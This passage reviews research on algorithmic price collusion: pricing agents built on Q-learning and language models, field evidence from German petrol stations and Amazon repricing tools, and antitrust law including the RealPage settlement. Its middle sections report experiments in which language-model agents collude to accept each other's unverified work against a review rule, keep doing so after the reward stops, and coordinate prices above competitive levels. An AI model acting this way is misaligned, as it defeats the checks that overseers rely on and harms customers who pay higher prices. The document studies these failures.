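*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that trained sellers paired with unfamiliar rivals in earlier studies needed roughly 40,000 rounds to restore collusion, which is more than a year if sellers change their prices every 15 minutes.

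Luo and colleagues asked whether collusion could return sooner if the sellers' owners chose their software well. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers, then matched sellers from different pairs for 10,000 rounds. Each owner could choose a more or less collusive trained strategy and set how fast it would keep learning. The researchers looked for equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither owner would gain by choosing differently.

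When both sellers had the same costs, the collusion index Δ reached about 0.70 in one equilibrium and 0.50 in another. When one seller had a unit cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion faded because the low-cost seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues found a Δ of 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their sellers had trained together with identical settings.

Much of the Δ of 0.70 that trained sellers reached with strangers at equal costs may come from new learning. Sellers that started with random strategies had no earlier collusion to remember, yet they reached about 0.65 against each other when they learned at the fastest rate. The researchers had also rescaled the trained sellers' estimates to reflect an expectation of collusive profits. Δ was lower with more pessimistic estimates, so the high starting estimates may explain part of the result.

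### Giving a language model a collusive past

A language model can carry the record of its dealings with one partner into its dealings with another. Luo and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5-mini pricing agents choose among four prices for 50 rounds. Before the market opened, some agents received a record of earlier play against a copy of themselves, a collusive Q-learning seller or tit for tat. The researchers kept this record in the prompt but deleted the plans and insights the agent had written about its old partner.

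An agent with no record of earlier play and no strategic advice charged the competitive price unless the market started at high prices. Against a range of opponents, it earned 11% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. An agent with the same instructions and a record of play against the collusive Q-learning seller earned 26%. Because only the record differed, this is good evidence that memory of collusion with one partner can encourage collusion with another.

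The most successful agent earned 37%. It had a record of play against tit for tat and advice to predict its partner's strategy. When cooperation broke down, it kept trying high prices, and with some partners it restored cooperation after a long period of competition.

Instructions could cancel much of the effect. When the researchers warned an agent that its partner might learn to exploit it, the record of play against the Q-learning seller brought it only 15%. The records were also unusually favourable to collusion, because the agents that produced them had a description of their opponent. Real sellers would have to work out a rival's strategy themselves.

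### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The prompt set the discount factor (δ) to 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

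| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learning seller with a fixed strategy | At least 1.51 | 2% | Never |
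| One patient, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | At least 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| Five patient | At least 1.51 | 15% | Never |

Where prices never converged, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the typical price was probably higher.

The percentages for three to five sellers differ from the 36%, 11% and 3% reported by Keppo and colleagues, who compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price of 2.00. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion, but five sellers still charged well above their competitive price after 1,000 rounds.

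Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one halved the increase in price. Under grim trigger, the price should have fallen further, to 1.47, because a seller that ignores the future always gains by undercutting. In one example run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The short-sighted seller was not fully exploiting its rival, since it would have earned slightly more by charging 1.55.

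### Why missing data lowered prices

Hiding one seller's view of its rival's prices had a slightly larger effect. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use to explain this, a seller notices a rival's price cut with probability ρ. The rival will keep to the high price if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + ρ(R − P))

where T, R and P are the profits from undercutting, colluding and competing. In the two-seller market, the δ needed to hold the monopoly price rises from 0.39 when a cut is always noticed to 0.56 when it is noticed half the time.

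But at the experiment's δ of 0.95, collusion can survive even if a seller notices only 4% of its rival's price cuts. A seller that can't see its rival's prices should notice more than that, because it can still see its own sales. If both charge 1.60 and the rival cuts to 1.55, the other seller's sales fall by about 9%. The agent in the experiment had this information but did not react.

The missing data may have done more harm by making it hard to agree on a price. In the run the researchers describe, the better-informed seller tried 1.65 early on, apparently to see whether its rival would follow. The rival couldn't see this and stayed at 1.60, so the better-informed seller settled at 1.55 and took some of the rival's customers.

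A Q-learning rival that had trained with another Q-learning algorithm caused similar problems. It changed prices so often that the language model had no steady price to follow. This mismatch prevented stable prices, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that it prevents collusion entirely. But when the Q-learning seller kept learning, the lowest prices were about as far above the competitive level as in the experiment with unequal data. That seller also had only 1,000 rounds to adapt, while Q-learning sellers needed 40,000 to restore collusion with each other.

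### When a difference helps the sellers

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests five times each with GPT-5-mini. Prices averaged 2.31 with two patient sellers, 2.00 with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and 2.09 with two sellers who had unequal data. The researchers take the lower prices in the mixed pairs as further evidence that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

However, all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.93. At 2.31, so many customers leave that the sellers earn little more than they would under competition. If both sellers charge the average price, Δ is about 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 for the pair with different patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data. Differences between the sellers therefore lowered prices but made collusion far more profitable.

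Pairing models of different sizes also didn't protect customers from high prices. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model reached a price almost as high as two large ones did, although it took more than twice as long to settle. In the run described, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one experimented. The smaller model eventually settled near 1.80, and the larger one then charged 1.75 to gain some extra sales.

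### Four companies' models in one market

Lee tested whether sellers need to use the same model to collude. Each market had four sellers, and the experiment used low-cost models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Four combinations used one model for all sellers, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one gave each seller a different model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

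The table shows Δ over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Market | Collusion index (Δ) | Average Δ of the same models in single-model markets | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
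| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

The GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so their negative Δ doesn't mean that they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing, and in two they fell below cost.

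Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

The effect of mixing models seemed to depend on which models were in the market. Mixed markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than the average of their single-model counterparts, and the other mixed markets were less so. Gemini opened at 3.00, above every other model's average opening price, and its price was still relatively high when it largely stopped changing, so the market settled at a higher level. Pairing Gemini with Claude also helped keep markets from getting stuck far above the monopoly price, which happened in one of the 20 Gemini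 and Claude markets, compared with four of the 20 all-Gemini markets.

These patterns are only suggestive. None of the seven mixing effects is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the Gemini and GPT result changed direction between two batches of ten runs. The best-supported effect is the fall in the market with all four models, which was almost the same in both batches and remained significant in a second test.

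The evidence that GPT affects price stability is much stronger. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. GPT kept moving its price towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals reacted to each move. One unpredictable model can therefore keep prices from settling, but customers won't necessarily pay less.

### Why the price leader earned least

Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the sellers that followed it. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller sells about 27% more units than a Gemini seller and makes only 7% less profit on each. Δ was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers.

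This gap could last because Gemini rarely retaliated once prices had settled. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT when paired with it. The order was the same in the market with all four models, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

Economists have long called this pattern price leadership. The leader supports a high price by giving up sales, and its followers charge a little less and take those sales. Leading can still be more profitable than not leading. If the two Gemini sellers in the market with DeepSeek switched to DeepSeek as well, they would no longer earn less than their rivals, but their Δ would fall from 0.59 to 0.24, the level in an all-DeepSeek market.

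Lee points out that this makes it harder to determine who is responsible. An investigator who looks for the firm that raised the price would find the one that gained least, while the firm that gained most might never have raised its price.

### Two agents with an impossible rule

Replacing a seller simultaneously changes its memory, its rival's situation and often its opening price. Another kind of collusion is easier to study because new agents behave predictably. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang created a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, check each other's work over a series of episodes.

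In each episode, both agents complete a task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. They then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, a record of everything the partner did. Logs are thousands of characters long, but each message can hold only 200, so the complete log never arrives and the agents should always reject. An episode counts as collusive if both accept.

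The reward, however, favors accepting the partner's work. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether that work is right. In *PROVE*, which trains a model to resist this kind of collusion, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the partner was right in about 87% of episodes. At that rate, always accepting earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, and always rejecting earns 1.3.

Agents learn to collude from experience. An agent that obeys the rule is usually told afterwards that its verdict was wrong, and it writes private reflections that it can read in later episodes. Shi and colleagues found collusion in about 94% of runs across ten models. Collusion never appeared in the first episode, and restricting the agents' history reduced it.

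The reflections appear to be an important step toward breaking the rule. Luo, Fu and colleagues examined published runs of the game and found that 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. After such a reflection, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting the next time in 64% of cases, compared with 11% after a reflection that did not relax the rule. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

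Unlike colluding sellers, these agents don't have to reward or punish each other, because accepting earns an agent more on average whatever its partner does. Two agents can arrive at the same shortcut independently. Shi and colleagues found that some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent relaxed it privately.

### Stopping the reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used this game to test what keeps collusion going after it has formed. The study used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and most pairs were two copies of the same model. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes, and Cahyono then saved its full history. Having 15 histories for each model let Cahyono resume the same 45 relationships under different conditions and compare the results.

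The next table shows how often both agents accepted after each change. The tests lasted up to five episodes if the reward stopped and up to four if it continued.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
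| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so the reward was necessary to start collusion. Most pairs that had started colluding continued after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

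The fall to 56% for GPT-6-Luna was not consistent enough across histories to be statistically significant, and it was specific to the task. In a small test with five histories, where the same model searched databases instead of checking programs, collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice but in only one of 25 when the agents knew it had stopped.

The penalty deducted 10 points whenever an agent accepted without a log. With this penalty, if the partner is right 87% of the time, accepting without a log loses 1.3 points on average and rejecting gains 1.3. The agents had only four episodes to notice this, so it is not surprising that an unexplained penalty had little effect. Telling them which rule they had broken worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

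Cahyono resumed only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer might have stopped more easily, so these percentages may be too high for agents in general.

### Replacing one of the agents

Cahyono simulated a new partner by erasing one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. With the reward stopped, the agent whose memory was erased never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted such work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

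This is strong evidence that the agents were not mainly reciprocating. An agent playing tit for tat would have started to reject as soon as its new partner did. The newcomer had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often than they had with their old partners, but the agents mostly kept accepting even though their new partner did not reciprocate. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

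If the reward continued, the newcomer could learn to accept as well. The table shows how many pairs colluded in at least two of the first five episodes after the replacement.

| Model | One agent kept its memory | Both agents were new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Keeping one colluding agent made collusion return faster for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. New DeepSeek pairs already colluded so quickly that keeping one could hardly speed it up.

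An experienced agent might speed up collusion by persuading the newcomer, or simply because only one agent still has to learn. The results for GPT-6-Luna fit the second explanation, because newcomers accepted only slightly more often with an experienced partner (40%) than new agents did with each other (31%). For Gemini, the rate rose from 22% with another new agent to 49% with an experienced partner, so the experienced partner probably influenced the newcomer.

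When the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion still returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when two new agents ran on the same mix of models. It returned fastest with DeepSeek newcomers, which were quick to accept unverified work with any partner.

### Which parts of memory matter

Erasing both agents' memories always ended collusion when the reward had stopped. Cahyono also erased the memories one part at a time, and the results differed for each model.

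| Erased from both agents | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Only one of the nine combinations ended collusion completely. Erasing the private reflections had surprisingly little effect, since they had closely predicted the first violations. But by the time Cahyono erased them, the agents had also accepted unverified work and explained why, so the rest of the record still contained the same lesson. Deleting an agent's notes while keeping its transcript may therefore change its behavior very little.

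In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, collusion also depended on how far back the agents could see. Agents that could see only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents that could see their full history colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. The agents with short memories stopped colluding once they could no longer see the rewarded episodes, even though they could still see recent episodes in which both had accepted.

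This suggests the agents remembered that accepting had benefited them, rather than just copying their latest moves. Another test supports this. Cahyono took histories from before collusion began, in which the agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents switched to accepting almost at once.

All of these agents kept a full transcript unless Cahyono removed part of it. Commercial agents often rely on summaries or search instead, which might lose what the agent learned earlier or preserve it in a shorter, more general form. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

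### A sensible response to a bad rule

The agents' behaviour was partly reasonable. They could not satisfy the rule, and the feedback repeatedly marked rejections as mistakes. An agent that treats review as a way to approve sound work has a reason to continue even without a reward, since most of its partner's work is sound. Cahyono accepts that relaxing the rule began as an adaptation but considers its persistence a problem, because the agents were told that the reward had stopped and the rule had not changed.

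The problem nearly disappeared as soon as the agents could follow the rule. Cahyono told them that they could now send complete logs, and also introduced faults into Bob's work. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted none of the faulty work in 45 episodes each, and Gemini accepted it twice in 45. Agents with erased memories did about as well. The test counted only faulty work, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have insisted on a log when the work was sound.

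Further tests with GPT-6-Luna found no sign of wider collusion. When an auditor asked whether the partner had sent its log, the agents never lied, even though the partner lost 10 points when they told the truth. They almost never accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong. They also obeyed a new rule that required only the last line of the partner's test results, although they had few chances to break it.

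The agents seem to have carried forward the belief that a summary is good enough evidence, rather than loyalty to each other. This belief survived a change of partner because it applies to any partner. A Q-learning seller's strategy, by contrast, depends on how one rival reacts, so it fails when that rival leaves.

### Replacing a seller

Price collusion may depend more on the partner. Cahyono ran a small pricing test with GPT-6-Luna, using the two-seller market and instructions from Fish and colleagues. Three of five markets reached stable prices near the monopoly level. Cahyono then continued each for ten rounds under three conditions.

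When both sellers kept their memories, their prices stayed near the monopoly level in all 30 rounds. Prices were near that level in only nine rounds when a new agent replaced one seller, and in one round when new agents replaced both. The high prices therefore depended heavily on what the two sellers remembered.

But customers did not benefit, because replacing a seller disrupted collusion by raising prices even further. The new sellers opened near the highest price mentioned in their instructions, well above the monopoly price. In the checking game, erasing memory restores the behaviour the operator wants because an agent with no memory follows the rule, but a pricing agent with no memory may not start from a competitive price.

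## Whether it happens in real markets, and what competition law can reach

All of these agents worked in simulated markets. Real sellers face changing costs, unpredictable customers and rivals that no experimenter chose. Economists have looked for the effects of pricing software at petrol stations and online shops, but companies rarely disclose what software they use or how much history it stores, so researchers mostly have to infer this from prices.

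### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. The government introduced this requirement partly because it feared tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap petrol. The rule also gave every station's software a nearly perfect record of its rivals' prices.

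Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices, a method two of them describe in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

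Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from its headquarters, and measured the effect of adoption due to that support. Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%.

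The most important result is that the effect depended on the competitors, which the average does not show. The 2021 version of the study, which treats each postcode as a market, gives these figures.

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

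Average prices rose by 4 cents per litre when both stations adopted, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. As the researchers revised their method, the estimated share of adopters fell from 30% to 20%, and the estimated average effect on margins rose from 9% to 15%. But the central result held up in the final version, where margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations if all of them adopted.

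Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this pattern, because they should also help stations with no competitors. Software did not raise average margins at those stations, and their highest prices fell.

### A year before margins rose

In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Around the same time, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting theirs, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always cuts its price too.

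The final version uses speed of response to identify adopters, so the method partly produces the faster reactions. The difference between price cuts and price rises is better evidence, because the method would not produce it.

The delay suggests learning, but not necessarily by the software. If the software had come with a fixed rule that made undercutting unprofitable, margins could have risen at once. A year is a short time for trial and error, though. Even a station that changed its price every five minutes would have only about 105,000 rounds in a year, and the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000. The software may have learned faster because it started with historical data or drew on many stations. But suppliers might also have improved their products during that year, or station managers might have gradually stopped overriding the recommended prices.

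According to Clark and Ershov, suppliers say in their promotional material that the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, including competitors' prices, and keeps adding new data. Suppliers also say that most customers let it run without human intervention. How far back it looks when it sets a price is unknown. The response the researchers observed requires very little memory, because a station only needs to know that its rival was charging more a moment ago.

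Other explanations remain. Two stations in the same market may have bought the same software, and a supplier with data from both could coordinate their prices without either program learning to punish. The researchers couldn't observe this, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use. A brand that supported the software might also have changed its pricing policy in other ways. A station that is alone in its postcode may still compete with one across the boundary, which makes the comparison with monopolies less reliable.

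### Repricing tools on Amazon

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that pricing software at first lowered prices on Amazon. Sellers that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. A simple repricing tool keeps a seller's price just below the cheapest rival's. If two sellers use such tools, they undercut each other until one reaches its minimum price.

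The companies that make these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $10, and one resets to $20 overnight. If the other is programmed to stay one cent below its rival, it moves to $19.99, and prices slowly fall again. When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price.

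The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger competition law, argues that real pricing algorithms lower prices only briefly before raising them. The Amazon results only partly support this. A market that went through the 9.67% fall and then the 11.4% rise would end with prices less than 1% above where they started. The two estimates also come from different events, and resetting cycles were relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

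In this example, one tool follows a timetable and the other reacts to the current price, so no seller needs to learn or remember past rounds. People designed the strategy. It resembles price leadership in markets where sellers use different language models, except that here the leader's price increase is planned.

### When one seller reprices faster

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used high-frequency price data from online retailers to show that some change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. Their model shows that these differences can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium, without collusion.

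Suppose, for example, that in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments, one seller sets its price once a day and the other's software quickly responds with whatever price is most profitable. The slow seller gains little by undercutting, because its rival will cut its price too. If the slow seller raises its price, the rival will raise its own by a smaller amount. If we ignore the short wait before the rival responds, the slow seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the fast one then charges 1.55.

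| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price if both move together | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Price if one reacts to the other | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Profit if both move together | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Profit if one reacts to the other | 0.237 | 0.295 |

The sellers' joint collusion index (Δ) is about 0.38. The fast seller never punishes anyone, since it only does what is best for itself at the time. It needs only its rival's latest price, so deleting its record of earlier prices would not lower prices.

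This explanation fits online shops better than German petrol stations. If a difference in speed had raised petrol prices, one adopter should have been enough. But Assad and colleagues found no change in markets where only one of two stations adopted.

### Recent evidence and language models

Amazon sellers also use software to bid for advertising, which can change how pricing algorithms affect prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, found that when algorithms set prices and advertising together, prices can fall below the competitive level. This could happen if sellers bid less aggressively against each other for advertising and pass on some of the savings. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the result depends on how much customers compare products. Prices rise above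 the competitive level when customers compare more, as they do for electronics. Advertising matters more for products like toothpaste.

If learned coordination can lower prices in some markets, researchers can't assume that customers pay more wherever it appears. They also can't tell from public prices and advertisements how much history a seller's software uses, so they can learn little about the role of memory from this evidence.

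None of this field evidence concerns language-model agents. The German data end in 2018, and the other studies cover repricing tools and similar pricing algorithms. The German study is the strongest evidence that software can soften competition outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that an agent with a written transcript and notes would do the same. A language model can start from a high price on its first day, so the year's delay may not apply to it.

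### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries punishes agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A company that chooses its own software, watches public prices and decides not to undercut its competitors has not made an agreement with them. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if tacit collusion follows.

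They give two reasons why authorities have concentrated on communication. It is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and when people coordinate, the rules they follow exist only in their heads. But an authority can inspect software's code, so some economists have proposed banning particular pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. For a language model, however, the relevant code may be little more than an instruction to maximise profit, and the tendency to keep prices high lies in the model's weights.

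A ban on collusive rules would also miss some harm. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) points out that ordinary pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion, as in the example with one fast seller. A ban on punishing rivals for price cuts would not apply to a program that only responds with its most profitable price.

The law can do more when rivals use the same supplier. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors never deal with each other directly, but each has an agreement with a central company that coordinates them. If the supplier's software also pools their confidential data, an authority can cite the contracts and data transfers as evidence.

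### The RealPage case

RealPage is the largest supplier of software that recommends rents to American landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential information from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information, and that by adopting the software as designed they had agreed to align their prices.

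In May 2026, a federal judge approved an antitrust settlement between the Department of Justice and RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement consists largely of rules about what software may remember. It distinguishes the data a program reads when it recommends a rent from the data used earlier to train it.

| Type of information | What RealPage's software may do |
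|---|---|
| Rivals' confidential data, when recommending a rent | Not use it, with narrow exceptions |
| Rivals' confidential data, in training | Use some of it if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Local effects in existing models | Nothing narrower than a state |
| Public data | Use it |

One exception allows new buildings without two years of records to use data from a building with a different owner in another metropolitan area. RealPage must also redesign features that limited rent decreases more than increases, and let landlords reject its recommendations.

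The 12-month delay would not be enough by itself to prevent collusion. If a seller can undercut for k rounds before its rivals respond, grim trigger still deters it when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T, R and P are the profits from undercutting, colluding and competing. In the two-seller market the right-hand side is 0.39. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year values next year's profit at about 0.9 of today's, so even punishment a year later would deter it. The limits on local detail matter more, because a model that can't distinguish areas within a state can't single out one building that cut its rent.

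The settlement does not stop software from tracking public prices. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, defines public data to include advertised rents, discounts and availability. Information can count as public even if it requires a paid subscription. Rents in signed leases remain confidential, but a pricing agent could store years of rivals' advertised rents and respond to every change.

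Later settlements restrict landlords too. A September 2026 proposal would bar Pinnacle from using another company's pricing software if that software was trained on other landlords' data. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) adds that the government may inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing software.

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Mondaq's *Last Year's Rent* notes that the federal deal's terms last seven years, unless the court extends them or they end early, and set no judicial precedent. Other courts can still decide whether using shared software amounts to an agreement. WSOC-TV reported after the approval that North Carolina's case was continuing. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the deal leaves them with nothing to pursue. The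 District of Columbia is also suing, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

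### New statutes and older proposals

In October 2025, California changed its main competition law through AB 325, which applies to "common pricing algorithms" in any industry. The definition, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price, whether or not the data is confidential. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

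California law prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. The law doesn't affect companies' own proprietary tools, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Morgan Lewis says that a federal complaint generally has to include facts that rule out independent action. A complaint under the California law only has to make an agreement plausible, which helps customers because they rarely have access to a seller's software before a case begins. The next table applies these rules to several kinds of pricing.

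| How sellers set prices | Is there an agreement? | Does AB 325 prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree to use the same pricing software to raise prices | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier coerces them into following its recommendations | Not required for this rule | Yes |
| Each chooses the same language model and watches public prices | Not from this alone | Probably not |
| Each uses its own software and watches public prices | Not from this alone | No |

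The third row describes most of the experiments with language models. Sellers that use the same model might be using a common pricing algorithm, but that doesn't break the law without an agreement or coercion.

New York's law A1417B targets rents. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith contrast its focus on algorithmic recommendations for housing with California's broader approach.

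In Europe, official advisers considered going further before the German petrol evidence appeared. Clark and Ershov describe a 2018 report by Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government. The commission suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, companies that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute. It also suggested reviewing whether EU law should hold the suppliers of such software liable. In 2019 a British expert panel said the legal approach might need to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms colluding by themselves. The petrol study provides some of that evidence, but it can't show whether the stations' programs learned independently or shared a supplier.

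### An agent's notes as evidence

A language-model agent may leave written plans that a court could read, whereas a Q-learning seller's table contains only numbers. If an agent writes that it will match a rival's price cut until the rival raises its price again, it has described the punishment that economists otherwise have to infer.

Such a note might show what one agent intended, but not that the other side agreed. A company can decide by itself to avoid a price war, whether a person or a program writes the plan. Messages between agents are more useful. For example, the private messages in which Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices would be evidence of explicit collusion. Notes could also help show what the company knew, for instance if an employee read a plan to punish a rival and left the agent running.

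A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its action, and the experiments show that notes can mislead in both directions. Lee's Gemini sellers got stuck at 3.00 and described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looked like an admission of collusion, but they had probably just made a costly mistake.

Innocent-looking notes are weak evidence that agents aren't colluding. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 sellers kept prices high while rarely mentioning price wars in their plans. An agent can also overwrite its notes every round, so the plan behind a price may no longer exist when an investigator asks for it. If courts treated notes as confessions, companies would have a reason to stop their agents from writing any.

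An investigator could test whether a note affects the agent's price by changing the note in a saved run and asking the model for a new price, as Fish and colleagues did. A court could ask for the same test with the notes removed and with a rival's price cut added to the record. The company would need to have kept the model version, the instructions and the full record the agent saw, since the notes alone would not be enough to repeat the decision.

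## Whether memory can be designed to keep cooperation and prevent collusion

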